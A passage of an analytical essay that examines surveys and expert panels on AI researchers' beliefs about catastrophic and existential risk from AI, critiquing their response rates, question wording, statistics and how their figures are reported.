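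Correcting for these imbalances would change the estimate little, and the correction for Asia would raise it. This partly answers a criticism by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and told Scientific American that the survey probably attracts junior people with less email. (A later section discusses her other objection, that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics.) The figures support her claim about who responds, but seniority seems to make little difference to the answers. The weakness noted earlier remains, because two professors who match on all these traits can disagree completely about AI, and one who finds the subject ridiculous may be less likely to respond.

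### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

Grace's main reply to the charge of selective participation tries to avoid this weakness by looking at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. On the form, "very little" meant that they could not remember thinking about it, and "a little" meant that it had "come up in conversation a few times". Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey because they fear for humanity, and most of them would not have recognised the organisers. Their median probability for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people do not account for the headline figure, because it would be the same without them.

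This is a convincing answer to the suspicion that campaigners swamped the survey. The $50 payment strengthens it, since it gave people a reason to take part whatever their views on AI. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a higher median, 9%, but there were too few of them to raise the overall figure.

The size of the difference between the two groups is uncertain because two tables in Grace and colleagues' paper conflict. One shows that 71% of those who had thought more, and 34% of those who had thought less, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. The next gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%, so one of the tables must contain an error. The figures for people who had thought less are compatible with each other, so Grace's reply does not depend on which table is wrong.

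Removing people with a strong interest from the sample addresses the problem of worried researchers who were too eager to respond, but not that of unworried researchers who refused. Dietterich, for example, has plainly thought about the subject and is absent from the data because of his firm view. If many others are like him, the respondents who had thought a lot about the subject are a biased sample of all the researchers who have, and analyzing those who had thought little about it will not reveal that bias. The respondents who had thought little may also be a biased sample, because researchers who find the future of AI a silly topic may have agreed to take part less often.

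The reply also makes the 5% less credible as expert judgement, to the extent that the figure comes from people who had barely considered the question. These respondents know how to build AI systems, but by their own account they had no worked-out view on what such systems might do to humanity. For many of them, 5% may have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The respondents who had thought more about the question are a better source of informed opinion, and their median was 9%. But they are also the group most open to the charge of self-selection because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, fear may have led them to think about the question in the first place.

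### Funding and ties

AI Impacts has received money for the survey from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and has also had support from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to human existence. According to Scientific American, these links have led some researchers to suspect that the movement influenced the survey's questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, told the magazine that some people in AI resent letting effective altruism set the agenda.

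Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little to gain by pleasing a funder. Much of the money goes to the respondents. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if that meant being obliged to introduce it. She also notes that she has written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think.

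This is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging the results, and sceptics can also check the calculations themselves, because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and released the full questionnaire and anonymised answers. Funding is more likely to affect which surveys exist. An organisation whose donors worry about extinction will ask thousands of researchers about it, and there may be no equally large survey on a question that another donor would have paid to ask. Grace told Scientific American that surveys on existential risk need not exclude everything else, but that there should be at least one. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether this survey receives a proportionate amount of attention.

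### How much of the 5% is extinction?

The direct questions combine human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the question with five outcomes mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace chose the broader wording because she is interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's story, whether or not everyone dies. She concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this wording makes it unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers tend to be more concerned about issues other than extinction.

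Extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future may have different causes, though for some purposes the distinction matters little, because either would be a catastrophe by almost anyone's standards. Extinction might come from engineered viruses or a hostile machine, whereas people could lose control gradually, by handing decisions to systems they can no longer do without. A respondent who answered 5% with loss of control in mind was not estimating a 5% chance of extinction, and AI Impacts did not ask for the probability of extinction by itself in any of its published rounds.

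## Surveys asking researchers about statements and worries

Dietterich complained that when a survey asks about extinction, even people who would never have raised the subject give a number. Survey teams can avoid this by asking respondents whether they agree with a statement, or by asking them to write down what worries them most. The open question also lets respondents choose the subject. But neither kind of answer measures the size of a risk, and someone whose main worry is misinformation has not said whether they think extinction is likely.

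### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest survey of this type. Their team at University College London (UCL) ran it between 20 June and 22 July 2024.

No ready-made list of AI researchers existed, so the team built its own from a preprint archive, a website where scientists post papers, often before journal review. The team collected 43,325 papers posted since January 2020 under the headings of AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team randomly selected 99,516 of them and sent each an invitation and two reminders, but offered no payment. One paper was enough for inclusion, so the list covered people whom the AI Impacts list would mostly have missed, such as scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists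 who study the technology. Three quarters of the respondents said that their job mostly involves AI.

The choice of whom to count affects the response rate more here than in the AI Impacts survey.

| Who counts as a respondent | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Everyone who completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Everyone whose answers the team analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

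O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, while AI Impacts, comparing it with its own survey, gives 4%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more informative because it counts only the 4,260 people whose answers produced the results. The team kept only completed questionnaires from respondents who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. That rule apparently removed 1,058 people, a fifth of those who finished, and O'Donovan and colleagues do not explain why so many finished without consenting.

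By any of the three counts, the response rate is about half or less of the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023, when it paid respondents. Grace also objects that the UCL team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias and did not make clear how it chose its population. The second objection no longer holds, since the 2026 paper describes the headings, the dates and the random draw. The first mostly still holds, because O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection took place but do not compare respondents with non-respondents, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

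According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater.

### Sorting 3,718 worries

The survey's open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. The team reduced these to 51 and assigned up to three to each answer.

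Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people, or 3.4%, named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues round this to 3% and describe the figure as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

That category is narrow. The team separately counted "alignment and control", the problem of making AI systems act on human values and stay under human control, which 4.0% mentioned. Many people who fear an existential catastrophe expect it to come from a failure to solve this problem. Because one answer could fall into both categories, the share in at least one of them is between 4.0%, if everyone who mentioned existential risk also mentioned control, and 7.4%, if nobody did. Three other categories cover related worries: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%)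 and disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12.0%, or about one researcher in eight. This is an upper limit, since it ignores overlap and includes answers that have little to do with disaster, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The main finding therefore holds even under a much broader count.

Some fears of mass death may have been counted under malicious use, the largest category. A respondent who fears that a terrorist will use an AI-designed virus, for example, is worried about malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the answers about misuse gave specific cases. The answers therefore don't show how many of these respondents were thinking of mass death.

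The number of categories also keeps every percentage low. The table has 50 categories, and the published shares add up to about 137% because many answers fell into more than one, so the average share is under 3%. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, but merging categories would change the ranking. For example, O'Donovan and colleagues find that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use.

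A closed question in the same survey shows how much the format affects the answers. Tech Brew reports that when respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. Yet fewer than 9% of those who answered the open question wrote about misinformation, because they had room for only one main worry and most named something else. The low figure for existential risk likewise means that few researchers put it first, and doesn't show how many would have ticked it on a list.

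Respondents' top worries depended partly on whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Just over half agreed that it was, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL survey's 3% is the share of respondents who rank existential risk above every other worry, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is a median estimate of the probability of an extinction-level outcome. The UCL result therefore does not refute the AI Impacts estimate. The 5% comes from AI Impacts' 2023 round, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents newer results from 2024.

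The median probability that researchers give to extinction does not limit the share who name it as their main worry, and the share does not limit the median. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance that AI floods politics with falsehoods at 90%, and all worry more about the falsehoods, then the median for extinction is 5% but none of them names it as the main worry. If 97 of them instead think extinction impossible and the other three think of little else, the median is zero but 3% name it.

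The two results are still odd together. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who answered the basic question gave an extinction-level outcome a chance of 10% or more. Suppose the UCL respondents held similar views, and everyone who named existential risk belonged to that 47%. Then only 7% of the people who thought the risk that high (3.4 in every 47) would have named it as their main worry. Using the 12% ceiling instead of 3.4% raises the share to about a quarter. The rest would have written about other worries, such as jobs or fake news.

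This makes little sense to someone who weighs dangers by multiplying probability by harm. A one-in-ten chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any ordinary harm from AI would cause. But people may worry more about what is near, visible and likely than about what is worst, and most versions of the AI Impacts question set no deadline, so the outcome could be far off. Respondents may also have been thinking of a loss of human control in which few people die. Or the 10% may never have been a firm belief, which would fit the large effects of wording in the same survey. Asking the same people both questions would help separate these explanations, but neither team did.

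### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left out probabilities. They argue that asking for one treats AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They also argue that a single number hides how unsure the respondent is and how differently researchers think, and that a question about extinction gives respondents no way to say that the risk lies elsewhere. They prefer to ask scientists to reflect on their own field. Karanam similarly values the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

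The point about expertise is strong, because the AI Impacts median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. The point about diversity is weaker. Answers to the probability questions varied very widely, which is some of the best evidence that researchers disagree. The median hides this variation, but anyone can publish the whole distribution. Neither a single number nor a single worry shows how uncertain the respondent is, and the worry comes with no indication of how strong it is. The UCL question also presumes that something about AI worries the respondent, and 1.4% of those who answered wrote that nothing did.

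Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody can avoid guessing, a point that also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to governments. She argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. She thinks such guesses should prompt more careful analysis. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody should ask for such guesses, but it does not settle the separate dispute over whether people who publish on machine learning are the right people to ask.

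O'Donovan and colleagues also remark that the organisation behind the rival survey focuses on existential risk. The first report on their own survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), describes the survey as part of Public Voices in AI, a project funded by the public funder UK Research and Innovation. A team interested in public debate will likewise tend to ask about harms that the public already discusses.

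### Worth worrying about, and overstated

Severin Field asked people whether they agreed with statements. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports replies from 111 people with machine learning experience, out of 1,090 Field emailed. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of AI safety specialists from a fellowship Field attended in Cambridge.

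For six of the nine statements, the table shows the share of respondents who agreed and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in short | Agree | AI safety specialists | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
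| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The abstract gives 78% for the first statement, and the body of the paper gives 77%. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. The averages for industry are above the midpoint on both statements. These views are compatible, since a person who puts the risk at 1% may think that is a serious matter for the profession and also think that colleagues who say 50% are exaggerating. Quoting only one of the figures makes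 the group sound either alarmed (77%) or dismissive (43%).

Field finds that the answers form two clusters. In the "AI as a controllable tool" view, AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously. Field grouped statements rather than respondents. The analysis links two statements when their correlation is at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of respondents must have combined parts of both views.

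Field's most ambitious suggestion is that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research and not from disagreement with it. Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, including staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to think that we can always turn AI off (−0.30).

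There is little evidence that familiarity with AI safety ideas makes researchers more concerned. Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned, between −0.06 and 0.09 for the three ideas Field tested. Where a link does exist, concern may lead to familiarity, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety specialists also know the vocabulary because of their jobs, and their answers alone could produce part of the correlation. Field also tested cause and effect with an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This result doesn't support the theory, though one short text is a weak test of what years of reading might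 do.

The sample is also smaller than the figure of 111 suggests. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, and the published correlations and significance levels imply that about 80 rated the statements. The paper reports about ten safety specialists, but every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them gave ratings. Nine in ten of those invited did not respond, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

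### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. People often summarize the survey with one result, that 36% of respondents agreed AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war.

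The exact wording is weaker than the summary. Respondents were asked whether it is "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could this century cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Because the statement contains "plausible" and "could", someone who thinks the chance is 1% can agree with it. It also doesn't mention extinction. The 36% includes those who agreed only weakly, on a scale with no neutral option, and leaves out those who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer.

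Many respondents criticised this statement. Some thought the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder one. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% therefore understates serious concern about AI's negative effects. That seems right for negative effects in general, but it doesn't raise the number who expect a catastrophe of this size. Others rejected the idea of AI "making decisions", because people choose the data, the design and the use. They may have disagreed with the statement for this reason while fearing the same disaster.

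The sample is also self-selected to an unusual degree. The team targeted the 6,323 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues and got usable replies from 327 of them, about 5%. It advertised on social media, on mailing lists and with stickers at a conference, rather than writing to each person, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. People based in the United States made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Agreement was higher among women, at 46%, and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority, at 53%.

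Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their peers would answer, a method other surveys on this subject could copy. On some questions the predictions were far off. Respondents expected 47% of their peers to believe that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. A researcher's impression of what the field thinks about catastrophe could be just as wrong.

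### High risks and high benefits at once

Agreement with single statements can also hide how opinions combine. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) emailed 29,655 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 2,352 (8%) completed most of the survey. They rated how likely AI was to bring each of five benefits, including better health and a stronger economy, and each of five risks: greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, lost jobs, and a change in what it means to be human.

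Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for grouping people with similar patterns of answers. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a version of the results in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' account of that paper, 40.9% of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. Among the American public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 4.4% positive.

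Bao analysed the same survey in a 2022 dissertation and also found 41% ambivalent, but classed 21% as sceptical and 9% as leaning towards ambiguous. So the size of the large ambivalent group seems reliable, but the sizes of some other groups depend on choices in the analysis.

None of the ten effects is a catastrophe, so these profiles don't show how many scientists fear one, but they help interpret the other surveys. A researcher who tells the UCL team that AI's benefits outweigh its risks may still think the risks are large, and Bao's results suggest that this combination is common.

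### What a signature measures

Supporters of strict controls on AI often cite open letters as evidence of what experts think. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Its evidence includes a one-sentence statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which hundreds of prominent people signed in May 2023. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

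The signatures show that many well-known scientists were willing to endorse the statement in public. The level of agreement is unknown because nobody counted the people who saw the statement and declined to sign. If organisers approach 500 AI researchers about a letter and 400 sign, 80% of those approached have signed, but those 400 are about 0.24% of the 165,226 authors on the UCL team's list. A missing signature doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, because some people never saw the letter, dislike petitions or have employers who would object.

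People who sign an open letter do not always agree with all of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The letter attracted over 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories, many of them experts whom the institute had approached personally, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole text. The respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, often because they were worried about nearer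 problems such as misinformation or the concentration of power.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for a university course. They spoke only to people who had signed, so the study doesn't cover those who refused. About a quarter of the signatories replied, so it can't establish how common such reservations were among the rest. It does show that some experts signed a text they largely rejected.

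A survey can ask people whether they agree with the text of an open letter, and so count those who disagree as well as those who agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did this with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and compared the result with two earlier polls that had used the same words. In the earlier polls, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. In the new survey, 93% of 89 people who had come to hear a talk on why superhuman AI would kill everyone agreed before the talk began. None of these groups was a sample of AI researchers, and the polls took place up to three years apart. Even so, the range from 40% to 93% shows that the number of people who endorse a statement means little unless we also know who was asked.

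## A three-round expert panel rating 24 AI risks

In most surveys of AI researchers, respondents work alone, so they cannot share good arguments or find out that they have misread a definition. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper, addresses both problems by letting experts exchange reasons anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds.

Anonymity is meant to make it easier for junior members to disagree with a famous professor and for people in a minority to speak up, which they may not do in a meeting. The repeated rounds help experts discover when they have understood a question differently. For example, one expert might put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and another at 30%, but the first has a million deaths in mind and the second a stock-market crash. When they read each other's reasons, they can notice the difference and answer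 the same question in the next round. If they still give 2% and 30%, they disagree about the risk itself.

Saeri and colleagues used this method in late 2025 to compare 24 risks from AI. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study with the University of Queensland. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed the design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

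### How the panel worked

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The 24 risks came from a classification that the MIT group had condensed from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

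Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, on average around eight of the 24. The number of raters therefore varied, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

For each risk, experts each distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. An expert who was sure of the outcome could put all the points on one level. The team defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table.

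| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Interference in elections |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic suppression of voters |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
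| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Worldwide collapse of democracy |

According to MIT FutureTech's project dashboard, when a risk could cause several kinds of harm at once, experts were told to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

The team also turned each distribution into a single severity score by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to levels 1 to 5, so the score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

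Experts did this twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations carry on as they are and take no new precautions against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

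Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the group's ratings, the full anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of them. Some changed their minds. After reading other people's comments, one expert changed their rating of schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting. Others restated their view and explained why they thought the majority was wrong.

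It is unclear how much the exchange affected the estimates of catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues publish the final figures but not the changes between rounds. Their examples of feedback on severity come only from the third round, so experts may have had only one chance to revise those estimates. The form also came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

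### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores.

| Risk | Severity score | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
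| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to build AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order of these five means little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a slightly different group of experts might have rated it below that level. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it.

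Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts lowered their estimates for every risk, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Besides the three in the table, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%. The biggest falls, of 8 to 10 percentage points, were for risks that started high. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or high estimates may have more room to fall. The study's results cannot show which explanation is right. One panellist wondered how much of the difference came from a habit of subtracting a round number, such as five or ten points.

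In a separate question, all 272 experts saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. The panel had no common priority. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and even the most popular choice got only about twice that.

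The two rankings also differ, with overreliance on AI eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. This may be partly because only people who said they knew the subject scored its severity, while anyone could choose it as a concern. Severity scores for different risks are also harder to compare because different people rated them. The 34 people who rated environmental harm were not the same group as the 120 who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities.

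### A consensus rule that did not cover catastrophe

Experts also used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk, and how responsible various groups are for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Without the second condition, an even split across three neighbouring answers would count as consensus. The supplementary files give the second threshold as 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition, so it is uncertain which version produced the published results.

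The experts often agreed by this rule. They mostly saw users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as the most responsible. Agreement was far more common at the top of the scale. When the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was 5, the experts agreed in 81% of cases, compared with 14% when it was 3. This gap is partly arithmetic. A median of 5 requires at least half of the experts to answer 5, which nearly satisfies the second condition, while a median of 3 can come from answers scattered over the whole scale.

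Saeri and colleagues did not apply the rule to severity because each expert spread points across several levels of harm instead of giving one answer. An expert who puts 10 points on minor harm, 40 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic has no single rating to compare with a median, and forcing a choice would have hidden that expert's uncertainty. That is a good reason not to use the rule, but the team could have reported another measure, such as the interquartile range of the points given to catastrophe.

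The omission matters because the panel was most divided on the probability of catastrophe, the question that produced the study's best-known figures. Most experts' overall severity scores were close to "substantial", but Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on that probability. The consensus the study reports is about other questions.

### An average, not a share of experts

The catastrophe figures are means, which a few high answers can pull up. A panel's mean would be 21.5% if every expert said 21.5%, but also if four out of five said 5% and the rest said 87.5%.

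The intervals in the table show how much the mean would be likely to vary if the team drew a similar group of experts again, not how far apart the experts were, so they do not distinguish these cases. But they still allow a rough estimate of the spread. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 12.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of raters gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean. Up to 84 experts rated this risk, which would make the standard deviation about 29 points. With only 66 raters it would be about 26.

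Either value for the standard deviation is larger than the mean of 21%. Nobody can answer below 0%, so answers spread evenly around the mean would have a standard deviation of at most 21 points. The answers must therefore have been lopsided, with many low ones and fewer very high ones, and the median was probably below 21%. The AI Impacts survey had a similar pattern. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

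The estimate for AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, illustrates the problem. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that this risk amounts to nothing, yet the panel's mean for catastrophe was at least 5%, so others must have answered far higher. (The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and experts interpreted the question in different ways, so Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts.)

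A mean probability is also easy to mistake for a share of people. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) has "One In Five" scientists thinking that AI could develop dangerous capabilities, while its summary correctly gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. If only one in five experts thought a catastrophe possible, the other four would think it impossible, and nothing in the study suggests that. Readers could make the same mistake on the project's own website, where MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* describes the bars in its chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although experts divided points among all five levels rather than choosing one.

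### A hundred billion dollars or a million deaths

An outcome counts as catastrophic if it passes the threshold for any one of the ten kinds of harm. A financial loss of $100 billion alone is therefore catastrophic, while an attack that kills 900,000 people is only severe by its death toll. The team did not ask which kind of harm each expert had in mind, so nobody knows how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to mass death.

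For some risks, the financial threshold may be low enough that ordinary economic change would cross it. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society was flourishing. Another expert could reasonably refuse to call this a catastrophe, so the two could give very different probabilities for inequality and unemployment while expecting the same future.

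It is also unclear whether the loss has to come from one event or can build up over five years. Four of the published comments, possibly all by the same person, treat the threshold as $20 billion a year. Two of them conclude that cyberattacks involving AI and AI-assisted scams have already passed it. Experts who read the scale this way could put all 100 points on catastrophe by 2030 because they think it has already happened. If 84 people rate a risk, each one who does this adds about 1.2 points to the mean. Experts wrote these comments in the second and third rounds, so exchanging reasons had not settled what the threshold meant, although a Delphi study should clear up this sort of confusion.

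Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey on six experts because some harms already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap. A loss of $50 billion is too large to be severe and too small to be catastrophic, and a panellist asked how to classify such a loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that the harms at each threshold may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule over the whole world, for instance, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

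These problems weaken the team's prominent comparison of AI with nuclear power and aviation. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, says those industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. But the experts' 10% covers several kinds of harm, including purely financial ones, so it can't be read as a 10% chance of a million deaths. It also measures belief, whereas engineers can base much of their estimate for a reactor or an aircraft on tests and past failures. A figure well below 10% for mass deaths alone would still be alarming, but the study does not provide one.

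### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning not to combine the figures for individual risks. Adding the 18 risks of at least 10% each would give at least 180%, which cannot be a probability. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. However, the risks are not independent, and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of them would end in catastrophe.

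One reason is that the categories overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other categories describe causes of harm more than harms. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other dangers, such as unsafe releases of AI. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm, arguing that its consequences belong under the risks it leads to. The first expert counted later harms under their cause and the second did not, so their figures are not comparable even though both followed the instructions.

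The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks can't be lower than the chance of a catastrophe from any single one. The experts who rated dangerous capabilities gave that risk an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, so to be consistent, their average estimate for some AI catastrophe by then must be at least as high. Michael Noetel, one of the study's lead researchers, told the public that experts see at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI, which understates the panel's average view if "catastrophic" keeps its broad meaning.

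### Who joined the panel

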